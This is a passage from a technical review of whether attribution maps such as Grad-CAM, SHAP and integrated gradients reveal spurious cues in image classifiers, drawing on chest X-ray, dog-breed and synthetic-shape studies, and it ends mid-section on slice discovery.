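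They then tested two of these suspicions by editing X-rays. Moving the letter marker from a positive X-ray to a negative one raised the model's log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Putting the negative X-ray's marker on the positive one lowered the log-odds by 5.63. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Four raised the negative X-ray's score by more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive X-ray's score by more. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they usually appear in positive ones, raised the log-odds by 6.57. These figures come from individual X-rays, so they show that the cues can have a very large effect, but not how often they determine the prediction.

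A third source of evidence was a generative network trained to turn negative X-rays into pictures that looked positive, and vice versa. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as hoped, but also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that these pictures typically fooled the original detectors. This confirms that the detectors used something the network had changed. But the network can change the lungs, markers and borders in the same picture, so the marker swap is better evidence about any single cue.

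DeGrave and colleagues also give the best reason not to rely on external tests alone. Networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam even at new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both hospitals, a detector could use sex as a cue and still pass the external test. A map might reveal such a cue if the cue has a specific location, as the letter marker does. Sex probably affects the appearance of much of the chest, so the map for a detector that relies on it could easily look normal.

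### Penalising evidence outside the marked region

In both studies, models whose maps highlighted the wrong regions also performed poorly elsewhere. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether this relation holds in general. They initially assumed that it did, which implied that training a network to ignore everything outside the medically relevant region should improve both its maps and its performance on new data.

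They built two tasks with a deliberate spurious cue:

- **Enlarged heart.** In the training data, 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart came from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and 90% of the healthy patients came from NIH. The test data had the opposite proportions.
- **Pneumonia.** In the training data, 90% of the pneumonia cases had one view, with the beam passing either from front to back or from back to front. In the test data, 90% of them had the other view.

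For comparison, they made a version of each task in which the site or view was unrelated to the disease. The training sets were small, with 5,542 X-rays for the heart task and 2,696 for the pneumonia task.

Each picture came with a mask $m$, which is 1 inside the relevant region and 0 outside. For pneumonia, the mask was a set of boxes experts drew around the signs of disease. For the heart, it was just a circle that left out the edges. Viviano and colleagues compared ordinary training with five alternatives.

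The simplest, which they call Masked, trains on pictures $\tilde{x}$ whose pixels outside the region are in random order, then tests on intact pictures. ActDiff trains on intact pictures but adds a penalty if the scrambled version produces different activations $o$ inside the network:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\lVert o(\tilde{x}) - o(x)\rVert_2.$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new penalty. The Adversarial method has the same aim, but it trains a second network to distinguish the activations of scrambled pictures from those of intact ones, and trains the classifier to make them indistinguishable.

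GradMask penalises the map itself. If $\hat{y}_0$ and $\hat{y}_1$ are the outputs for "healthy" and "sick", it adds the size of the input gradient outside the region:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\left\lVert \frac{\partial\,|\hat{y}_0 - \hat{y}_1|}{\partial x}\,(1-m)\right\rVert_2.$$

The last method, Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), does much the same with the gradient of the log-probabilities.

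### Measuring where the heat lies

To score a map, Viviano and colleagues kept its strongest pixels, as many as there were pixels in the mask, and computed the intersection over union (IoU) of the two regions:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

where $A$ is the highlighted region and $B$ is the mask. If each has 100 pixels and they share 50, the union has 150 pixels and the IoU is 0.33. An IoU of 0.05 means that only about 10 of the 100 highlighted pixels lie inside the mask.

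These scores need to be compared with chance. If the mask covers a share $q$ of the picture, a random map has an expected overlap of $q$ and an IoU of about $q/(2-q)$. This IoU is 0.33 for a mask that covers half the picture and 0.05 for one that covers a tenth. IoU is therefore useful for comparing networks on the same pictures, but a higher IoU on hearts than on pneumonia means very little.

IoU also shares a weakness with the measure $E$ in the face study. Sarpong and Commey point out that IoU mixes agreement with the expert and agreement with the model.

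### Crosses and squares

Viviano and colleagues first tried an artificial task in which the network had to tell pictures with one cross from pictures with two. Every picture also contained a small square in one of the bottom corners, and which corner it was in indicated the correct answer. In the test data, the corners were swapped.

The ordinary network learned to use the square and got an AUROC of 0, meaning that it ranked every negative test picture above every positive one. Masked, ActDiff and Adversarial all learned to use the crosses. GradMask and RRR stopped the networks from relying on the square, but their training was unstable and they never did as well as the other three. Across all the networks, IoU and AUROC rose together, so better-placed maps did go with better performance in this test.

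In one exception, the Masked networks' maps highlighted the square even though the networks had never seen it during training and gave the right answers. A likely reason is that filters responding to the edges of a cross also respond to the edges of a square.

### What happened on real X-rays

The next table gives AUROC followed by the IoU of the integrated-gradients maps. Each value is an average over ten networks trained from different random seeds.

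| Training method | Heart, site is a cue | Heart, no cue | Pneumonia, view is a cue | Pneumonia, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 / 0.33 | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.20 / 0.05 | 0.76 / 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 / 0.38 | 0.90 / 0.39 | 0.56 / 0.08 | 0.50 / 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 / 0.58 | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.68 / 0.02 | 0.60 / 0.05 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 / 0.32 | 0.92 / 0.40 | 0.62 / 0.05 | 0.65 / 0.04 |
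| GradMask | 0.74 / 0.50 | 0.94 / 0.48 | 0.49 / 0.08 | 0.75 / 0.11 |
| RRR | 0.57 / 0.33 | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.21 / 0.05 | 0.75 / 0.10 |

On pneumonia, ActDiff raised AUROC from 0.20 with ordinary training to 0.68, the largest gain of any method, though Adversarial and Masked came fairly close. But its maps got worse, with IoU falling from 0.05 to 0.02. IoU also fell when the maps were made with the input gradient or occlusion. One passage in the study calls this a minor increase, but the study's figures show a decrease with all three attribution methods. GradMask had better maps than ordinary training, but its AUROC was 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

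A reviewer who had only the maps could seriously misjudge the networks on the heart task too. ActDiff's networks, trained on the data with the site cue, had the best maps, with an IoU of 0.58. Ordinary networks trained without the cue had an IoU of 0.42, but their AUROC on their own test set was 0.93, compared with 0.73 for ActDiff.

The smaller differences on the heart task deserve less weight. The three methods that beat ordinary training when the site was a cue raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07, while the standard deviation between random seeds was 0.03 to 0.09. Because AUROC varied so little, IoU was unlikely to predict it well.

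### Cues that have no place of their own

Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalization may not always be confined to a particular part of the image. The direction of the X-ray beam, for example, changes how both the lungs and the shoulders look. A network can therefore rely on the beam direction while using only pixels inside the box, and a penalty on pixels outside the box does not prevent this.

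ActDiff can miss some cues even outside the box. Scrambling the pixels there destroys shapes and text but keeps the same mix of light and dark. A network that uses the background's average brightness therefore produces the same activations for the original and scrambled images and is not penalized.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports cues of this kind in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays. It used classifiers that each respond to a single property of an image, such as sharpness. If such a classifier can separate positive from negative X-rays, that property could serve as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast each separated the two classes in COVIDx, but not in three collections that medical professionals had put together. Like the colour cast in Camelyon17, neither property has a location that a heatmap could highlight.

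A map can also look reassuring when the classifier's training set is biased, which is the opposite of the corner marker case. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux found that the LRP maps matched areas that radiologists consider important for COVID-19, but their tests still revealed a dataset bias.

### What can be said for the maps

However, the maps of the ordinary networks did change in the expected direction, which supports using maps to find spurious cues. When the site predicted an enlarged heart, the heat moved towards the shoulders, and IoU was 0.33 instead of 0.42. When the view predicted pneumonia, the heat moved towards the shoulders and abdomen, and IoU was 0.05 instead of 0.10. The other two attribution methods also gave lower IoUs in both cases. A radiologist who saw the average maps side by side might well have picked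 the right network.

The relation broke down mainly when Viviano and colleagues changed the training method. This isn't surprising for GradMask, whose penalty acts directly on the gradients that the maps display. A network can reduce those gradients without learning anything new about pneumonia, so its improved map is weak evidence that anything else improved. Most developers don't train with such penalties, so the comparison between ordinary networks is more relevant to them.

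But that comparison needs a second network trained on data without the cue, and a developer who had such data would use it for the product. A developer with only one network can't tell whether an IoU of 0.33 is low without knowing what a sound network would score on the same pictures.

Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that they used small samples and severe shifts in one field of medicine. A correlation of 90% to 10% would rarely reverse at a new hospital. More often it would be weaker or absent, and a network that relied on it would lose some accuracy instead of ranking patients backwards. Their experiments therefore don't rule out a useful relation between maps and performance under milder shifts.

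The penalties also depended on outside data. Viviano and colleagues chose $\lambda$ using validation images that had the same reversed correlation as the test set. When they repeated the experiment with validation images that matched the training set, and fixed $\lambda$ at 1, the heart networks with ordinary training had an AUROC of 0.96 in validation and 0.64 on the test set. On pneumonia, ActDiff had 0.83 in validation but 0.33 on the test set, slightly below the 0.37 of ordinary training. ActDiff's large gain therefore depended on having images from a different environment. Anyone who has such images and their labels can measure the failure without a map.

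Training on explanations has had mixed results on ordinary photographs as well. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) introduces ALIGN, which trains a network's predictions and explanations together. In six tests on photo collections other than the one used for training, ALIGN had higher accuracy than ordinary training in five. Its AUC was higher in four and lower in the other two, by about 3 and 5 points. These figures compare training methods, so they don't show whether better maps went with better predictions.

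### Can a map flag a single wrong answer?

A hospital might also use maps case by case, trusting an answer when the map highlights the lungs and checking it otherwise. Viviano and colleagues compared the average maps for right and wrong answers. The maps clearly differed on the crosses, but the researchers saw no obvious pattern on the X-rays.

*Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (Paul, 2026) reports a similar comparison on photographs of diseased rice plants. Networks trained on one of three collections had an average F1 score of 0.719 on that collection and 0.436 on the others (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Paul suspected that the background caused the drop, since one collection had white studio backgrounds and the others came from the field. If the networks relied on the background, the attribution maps for wrong answers might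 show more heat near the border of the picture.

The Grad-CAM maps did not show this. The average border score was 0.875 for correct answers and 0.765 for wrong ones, where 1 means as much border heat as on a uniform map. The difference was far from significant (p = 0.462), but the comparison used only six correct and six wrong answers. To reach significance at the 5% level, the same group would need the higher score in at least 31 of the 36 possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. A border score with a true AUROC of 0.7 would be a useful warning, but a test this small would miss it about four times out of five.

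Paul considers the reversed direction a more fundamental problem than the small sample. But with only six pictures on each side, the direction could easily be chance too. The border is also a crude stand-in for the background, because a band extending 15% in from every side covers 51% of the picture, and on a close-up much of that could be leaf.

In another experiment in the same study, Paul tested the background's effect directly by blacking out everything except the leaf and retraining the networks. With the better of two ways of finding the leaf, F1 rose by 0.066 on average over 36 comparisons (p = 0.062). This result is more informative than the 12 maps, but it only suggests that the background is part of the problem.

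A far larger test is available for chest X-rays. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on NIH data. They examined 303,768 decisions by each model, at the training hospital and at two other sites, one in the United States and one in Vietnam. Their measure of placement corrects for the size of the region:

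$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the region}}{\text{share of the picture inside the region}}.$$

If the lungs take up 30% of the picture and receive 60% of the attribution, enrichment is 2, while a random map would score about 1.

Chapagai and colleagues asked whether enrichment helps detect errors when the model's confidence is known. They calibrated an error detector at the training hospital using confidence alone, then added enrichment. Adding enrichment never raised the detector's AUROC by more than 0.011. Grad-CAM was also much worse than radiologists at locating the findings, with a hit rate of at most 0.575, compared with 0.888 for the radiologists.

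For the convolutional network, the relation between enrichment and correctness even reversed from one hospital to another, so adding enrichment made the transferred detector worse. Suppose that at the training hospital, 5% of answers with well-placed maps are wrong, compared with 15% of answers with badly placed maps. The developer would send the answers with badly placed maps to a radiologist. If the rates are reversed at the next hospital, the radiologist checks the safer answers while the riskier ones go through unchecked.

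This is strong evidence against using the placement of Grad-CAM heat as a warning for individual X-rays. It is weaker evidence against using maps to detect a model's reliance on a token or a letter across thousands of patients, the fault DeGrave and colleagues were looking for. To test maps as a warning of that kind of fault, researchers would need to rank many ordinarily trained networks by their maps before measuring any of them at a new hospital.

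## Can people find an unknown flaw by looking at the maps?

When DeGrave and colleagues looked for a cause in the maps, they already knew that their COVID-19 detectors did badly on X-rays from Spain. A developer with one network and no outside data has no such warning. The maps can help that developer only if they contain some trace of the fault and the developer notices it and understands what it means. Researchers can test both conditions by planting a fault and checking whether a program or a person can find it.

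In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four faults. Two were data bugs: a background in the training pictures that gave away the class, and wrong labels on 10% of the training pictures. The third was a model bug, a network with some weights reset to random values. The fourth was a test-time bug, a test picture unlike the training data. The researchers tested about 15 attribution methods, including the input gradient, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and several versions of LRP.

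### Birds in the sky and cats with a ball

To create the background bug, Adebayo and colleagues pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images could tell empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

They compared each map with an ideal one that had all its heat on the background, using the structural similarity index (SSIM). For a small window at the same position in maps $a$ and $b$, the index is

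$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical maps score 1.

Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against the ideal map. Adebayo and colleagues put more weight on a second reference, each method's own map of the empty background. All methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against this reference, but these scores seem too high. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies under random noise, scored 0.98 on the second reference and only 0.075 on the first. Nearly blank maps could produce this result. If both maps are blank in a window, every average and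 variance is zero, and the formula gives exactly 1.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) object to the ideal map. They found that a network trained on the same data can also classify the animals without the backgrounds. If the network uses both the animal and the background, the ideal map is wrong, because heat on a bird's wing is then correct.

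Their own test avoids this problem. They collected photographs of similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so that nothing in a photograph could predict its label. They then altered only the pictures with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. A network that gets 95% of the test pictures right must be using the alteration, because luck would practically never produce such a score. If $F$ is the region that the alteration can affect and $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$, the region's share of the attribution is

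$$\text{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|},$$

which should be close to 100%.

Seventy of the 100 networks passed the 95% mark. SHAP did best of the five attribution methods, placing on average 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the picture. A random map would place 40% there. The methods were generally better at showing that a watermark was present than that it was absent, even though "no watermark" was the reason for every negative answer. Only SHAP on watermarks consistently gave more attribution to the alteration as it became easier to see. No method was reliable on faint artifacts, which are where developers need the most help.

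Zhou and colleagues also made the bird itself useful by keeping each original label with a probability of 0.8. A network could then reach an accuracy of 80% from the bird alone and 100% with the alteration, compared with 50% from guessing. Shapley's rule divides the credit for accuracy as follows:

$$\text{alteration: } \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 0.8)\bigr] = 0.35, \qquad \text{bird: } \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.8 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\bigr] = 0.15.$$

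The alteration should therefore get at least 70% of the attribution. On watermarks, SHAP's share did fall as the bird became more useful. On other alterations it showed no such trend, although it approximates Shapley values. (SHAP divides the score of a single prediction, though, while this rule divides accuracy over a whole test set, so the two need not match.)

A person may still notice a cue that has a low share of the attribution. Suppose a watermark covers 5% of the picture and each of its pixels has ten times the attribution of any other pixel. Its share is only $0.5/(0.5 + 0.95) \approx 34\%$, but it would be the brightest area on the map.

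Schaaf, de Mitri and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification*, planted a cue that is easy to see by adding a ball to every cat picture in a collection of cats and dogs. When they removed the balls, the accuracy of one network, an EfficientNet, fell from 99% to 74%. The fault was visible in the maps of the cat pictures. In networks trained without balls, 70% to 90% of the attribution lay on the cat and 5% to 10% where the ball was. Training with balls lowered the cat's share to between 20% and 50% and raised the ball's to between 30% and 80%.

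The maps of the dog pictures were misleading. Most of the heat still lay on the dog, as it did in the networks without the flaw. But when Schaaf and colleagues replaced the most highlighted regions with random values, the faulty EfficientNet's predictions dropped by at most 0.01 on average, compared with 0.18 to 0.36 for the EfficientNet trained without balls. The faulty network had probably learned to answer "dog" whenever it found no ball. A reviewer who examined only the dog pictures would see well-placed maps, just as the toy detector's map of an untagged horse lies wholly on the animal.

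### Wrong labels, reset weights and unfamiliar pictures

Training on wrong labels changed the maps little. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues compared two maps of the same training picture, one from a network trained on the correct label and one from a network trained on the wrong label. The structural similarity (SSIM) of the two maps, where 1 means identical, was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all methods. This would be expected if a network needs a dog's ears to recognise a picture, whether it has learned to label that picture "dog" or "bird". Methods that keep only absolute values also don't show which of the two labels the ears counted towards.

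The two networks may also have given the same answer for many of these pictures. Training accuracy was about 93%, and if this was measured against the flipped labels, the network may have learned as few as a third of them. Similar maps would be correct for the pictures whose flipped labels it did not learn.

The test for model bugs comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which examined whether maps change when the weights or the training labels are random. In the 2020 version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of a network trained on ImageNet with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the top. A map that explains the network's prediction should change as soon as the top layer is randomized.

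The maps from several methods hardly changed, including those from guided backpropagation, PatternNet, Pattern Attribution and one preset of LRP. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient layer by layer but discards the negative values as it goes. These methods all change the normal calculation so that mostly positive contributions add up.

A simplified example shows why this erases the information from the top. Suppose every layer passes its signal down through the first of these matrices:

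$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the top layer sends down $(1, 0)$, the result after three layers is $(14, 13)$. If it sends down $(0, 1)$, the result is $(13, 14)$. The two maps would look the same, although the top layer sent down different vectors. With the second matrix, which keeps the negative entries, the results are $(14, -13)$ and $(-13, 14)$, so the maps would look different.

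The input gradient, integrated gradients and ε-LRP did better on this test. Passing it is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on every weight and still be hard to interpret. Failing is more informative, because a map that stays the same after someone scrambles the layers that choose the class can't show why the network chose that class.

For the test-time bug, Adebayo and colleagues used small greyscale pictures of clothing. They compared maps of these pictures from a network trained on clothing with maps from networks trained on other data. With integrated gradients, the maps from the clothing network and a network trained on handwritten digits looked alike (SSIM 0.69), but their pixel rankings were unrelated (rank correlation −0.003).

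Much of the resemblance probably comes from the picture. Integrated gradients with a black baseline leaves black pixels blank, so a map of a shoe on a black background will show the shoe's outline. The blank areas also raise SSIM. If half the windows are blank in both maps, those windows alone add 0.5 to the score. Someone could easily find the map of an unfamiliar picture reasonable. Detectors such as GAIA avoid this particular problem because they don't depend on how a map looks.

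### When nobody has named the cue

In the background test, Adebayo and colleagues knew where to look. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examined the harder case of a cue that the developer does not suspect. The researchers used photographs of ten dog breeds, X-rays of knees with arthritis, and X-rays of hands, which doctors use to estimate a child's stage of growth. The data were semi-synthetic, meaning that the researchers added the cue to real pictures. The cue was a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a slight blur of the background, and it appeared on only one class, such as hands from before puberty.

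They checked that each network relied on its cue by adding the cue to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. If $j$ is the class that carried the cue in training, the score is

$$P\bigl[f(x \text{ with cue}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\bigr].$$

They called a network spurious if this probability was above 0.85 and normal if it was below 0.1 for all three cues. They then used SSIM to make four comparisons:

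- **Known cue:** the spurious network's map of a picture with the cue, against an ideal map with heat only on the cue. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern:** the spurious network's map of a clean picture, against the normal network's map of the same picture. A high value is bad, because the fault leaves no visible trace unless the cue is present.
- **False alarm:** the normal network's map of a picture with the cue, against the spurious network's map of it. A high value is bad, because the sound network looks faulty.
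- **False alarm against the ideal:** the normal network's map of a picture with the cue, against the ideal map for the spurious network. A high value is again bad.

The table gives the results for the input gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, in that order.

| Comparison | Hands, tag | Dogs, tag | Hands, blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.65 / 0.66 / 0.67 / 0.81 | 0.71 / 0.76 / 0.79 / 0.88 | 0.21 / 0.20 / 0.19 / 0.13 |
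| Cause for concern | 0.37 / 0.39 / 0.35 / 0.75 | 0.42 / 0.41 / 0.39 / 0.64 | 0.28 / 0.29 / 0.24 / 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 / 0.55 / 0.53 / 0.68 | 0.59 / 0.64 / 0.68 / 0.73 | 0.48 / 0.49 / 0.47 / 0.51 |
| False alarm against the ideal | 0.56 / 0.53 / 0.46 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.73 / 0.77 / 0.81 | – |

The maps could reveal the tag to someone looking at a tagged picture, but they mostly failed to reveal the blur. The failure on blur is less certain than the table suggests, because another table in the study's appendix appears to report the same comparison with values of 0.49 to 0.92.

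The false alarms are more worrying. On the dog pictures, the normal network's input gradient scored 0.76 for similarity to the ideal map of a network that relies on the tag, while the network that did rely on the tag scored 0.71. A reviewer could therefore wrongly conclude that a normal network relies on the tag. Clark and colleagues had a similar result with their watermark, which stood out even in the maps of networks trained on images without it.

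The evidence that clean pictures reveal nothing is weaker. The study's rule of thumb is that an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity. Apart from guided backpropagation, the methods scored between 0.24 and 0.42 on the comparisons in the table, so the maps of the spurious and normal networks looked different. But the study lacks a baseline. Two normal networks that started from different random weights might also score 0.37, in which case the difference would have nothing to do with the cue. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks of each kind, so they could have made this comparison.

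They also tried ACE, which cuts pictures into segments and treats recurring segments as candidate concepts, so nobody has to name the cue in advance. Its segmentation isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and was ineffective on the stripes and the blur.

### Training a classifier to read the maps

The map could still contain a trace that SSIM misses. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human viewer with a second classifier, which decides from a single explanation whether the network it explains relies on a spurious cue. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60. The Explainer Divergence Score is the second classifier's accuracy, where 50% is chance.

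The idea comes from information theory. Let $P$ be the distribution of maps from spurious networks and $Q$ the distribution from normal ones. For an ideal classifier, the average cross-entropy loss in bits is

$$1 - D_{\text{JS}}(P, Q),$$

where the Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\text{JS}}$ is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose a map can only have a bright corner or a dark one, and that 90% of spurious networks and 10% of normal ones produce a bright corner. The divergence is then about 0.53 bits, and the best possible accuracy is 90%. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy because their classifiers were usually not good enough for the formula to hold.

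The study used two collections of computer-generated shapes. The cues were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole picture. The table shows the accuracy on heatmaps from integrated gradients. The "unrelated" columns cover pictures that lacked the cue and came from a class that never had it in training.

| Cue | dSprites: all pictures | dSprites: unrelated | 3dshapes: all pictures | 3dshapes: unrelated |
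|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 80% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83% | 69% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 72% | 61% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

In a separate test, Cardozo and colleagues invented an ideal explainer that highlighted only the stripe or the shape, depending on which the network used. Its maps of unrelated pictures were the same for both kinds of network, so no classifier could have used them to tell the networks apart better than chance. But a classifier could identify the kind of network from the real heatmaps on 3dshapes almost every time, even though Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of it in them.

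Their ideal explainer also shows a weakness of SSIM. On the cause-for-concern measure, its maps scored 0.991 and maps of noise scored 0.996, so the measure barely separated the two. The second classifier was 82% accurate on the ideal maps and 51% accurate on the noise.

However, the test does not show that anyone could find an unknown cue this way. The second classifier learned from 70 networks with the same cue it later had to detect. A developer who could train those networks would already know about the cue. A harder test would train the classifier on networks that rely on a square and apply it to networks that rely on a stripe. The classifier can also use any difference between the two batches of networks, including side effects of training unrelated to how much a prediction depends on the cue.

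The two studies are compatible because Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a fault visibly changes a map, while Cardozo and colleagues tested whether it changes the map at all. A heatmap of 10,000 pixels can contain a faint, regular pattern that a trained network detects easily but a person misses.

### What people noticed

As part of a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues ran a test with 54 people from a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom had some experience with machine learning. The participants played the role of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. For each network, they saw pictures of four dogs at a time with the predicted breeds and the attribution maps, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the network was ready for sale.

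Participants firmly rejected the network with a reset top layer, the one trained on random labels, and a sound network applied to breeds it had never learned. They cited the wrong predictions as their main reason and rarely mentioned the maps. This is weak evidence about the maps, because anyone who can tell common dog breeds apart could see that the predictions were wrong. The "wrong labels" network was also an extreme case, since its training labels were entirely random, whereas only 10% were wrong in the experiment that compared maps.

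The background bug is more useful because the network's answers were right. Every breed had its own scenery, with beagles in a canyon and Chihuahuas against a blue sky, in both the training and the test pictures. The average ratings were:

| Attribution method | Sound network | Network that uses the background |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

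Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify faulty models from attributions. That seems too pessimistic for two of the three methods. With the input gradient and SmoothGrad, participants rated the faulty network 1.5 and 1.8 points lower than the sound one, and most said the map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected. With integrated gradients, they rated the faulty network slightly higher.

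But the pictures alone may have made people suspicious, since the dogs stood in front of pasted scenery. The study had no group that saw the pictures and predictions without maps, so we can't tell how much of the fall in ratings the maps caused.

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues added such a group. It had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. Only some learned in advance that the network might rely on a spurious cue. Besides SmoothGrad maps, the study tested TCAV, which estimates how strongly a class depends on a concept the user defines with example pictures, and influence functions, which list the training pictures that most affected a prediction. The table shows the median ratings on the same five-point scale.

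| Participants saw | Not warned: normal / spurious network | Warned: normal / spurious network |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |

Only participants who had both TCAV scores and a warning rejected the spurious network. TCAV had an advantage, because the tag can appear among the scores only if someone has already defined it as a concept. The SmoothGrad group was undecided about the spurious network with or without a warning. The warning should have helped if their only problem was looking in the wrong place.

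Still, the maps may have had some effect. Without a warning, people who saw only predictions gave both networks a median rating of 4, while those with SmoothGrad maps gave the spurious one a 3. The study marks this rating as statistically significant. A median of 3 won't stop a company from selling a faulty classifier, but it might prompt a reviewer to cover the tag and run the network again, which would show whether the network relies on the tag. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to support much more than this.

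Better attributions would not solve the whole problem. Adebayo and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) in which people had trouble debugging a linear model of house prices even when they could see its coefficients. Those coefficients describe the model exactly, so inaccurate explanations cannot have been the cause. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that LRP maps helped people understand an image classifier better but were of limited use for predicting its answers on new pictures. In a large study by Nguyen and colleagues (2021), attribution maps helped people no more than seeing the most similar training pictures did.

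In most real reviews, the cue is not on every picture of the class, which makes it easier to miss than in these experiments. In PASCAL VOC, a fifth of the horse pictures carry the copyright tag, so someone who examines the maps of four random horse pictures has a 41% chance ($0.8^4$) of seeing no tag. If only 2% of the pictures carried it, the chance would be 92%. Clustering the maps first, as SpRAy does, helps reviewers see a cue that only some pictures carry.

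Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test their attribution method before anyone examines the real network. The developers train a network that must use a known artifact and check that the method highlights the artifact. They could also test their reviewers by mixing this network's maps with those of sound networks and asking which networks are faulty. This would show how often the reviewers miss a fault and how often they call a sound network faulty, at least for artifacts like the planted one.

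## How other diagnostics compare

Reviewing attribution maps takes time that a reviewer could instead spend labelling images or running a method that doesn't use maps. Whether the maps are worth reviewing depends on what those alternatives would find.

### Accuracy on a labelled subgroup

The simplest alternative is to pick a subgroup and count the classifier's errors on it. Suppose a skin-lesion classifier is right on 92% of all test photographs, and its developer wants to know how it does on photographs with ink marks. The developer collects 60 of them, and the classifier gets 42 right, an accuracy of 70%. A standard 95% interval for a share $\hat p$ measured on $n$ pictures is

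$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96,$$

which here runs from about 57% to 80%. The whole interval lies well below 92%, so 60 photographs are enough to show that the classifier does worse with ink, though the shortfall could be anywhere from 12 to 35 points. Ten photographs with 8 correct answers would give an interval from 49% to 94%, which settles nothing.

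This test needs the classifier's answers, the correct diagnoses and a note of which photographs have ink, but no access to the network's weights or training data. Most of the effort usually goes into finding photographs with ink. If 2% of the photographs have ink, someone has to look through about 3,000 to find 60, which takes a little over four hours at five seconds each.

Counting errors by subgroup doesn't explain them. The ink might hide the edge of the lesion, or the classifier might treat it as a sign of cancer. An attribution map could suggest which, and so could painting out the ink. More seriously, the count covers only subgroups that somebody thought of and that the test set contains. The case for attribution maps therefore depends on how well they help when nobody knows which subgroup to label, and other methods address that problem too.

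### Searching the errors for a pattern

Slice discovery looks for such subgroups automatically. It represents each picture as a list of numbers, usually a network's internal features, and searches for a group on which the classifier makes unusually many errors. It needs the correct class of every picture but no subgroup labels.

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version called Barlow. Its features come from a second network, trained to withstand small input changes designed to cause errors. People can often recognise what a feature of such a robust network responds to, which is much harder with an ordinary network. Barlow fits a decision tree that predicts from these features whether the classifier is wrong. To keep the rules short, it handles one class at a time, uses the 20 features most informative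 about the errors, and allows at most three levels of splits.

Barlow evaluates a cluster by its error rate and its error coverage, the share of all errors that fall in the cluster. The table shows two clusters it found for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The figures for the remaining pictures were calculated from the published figures.

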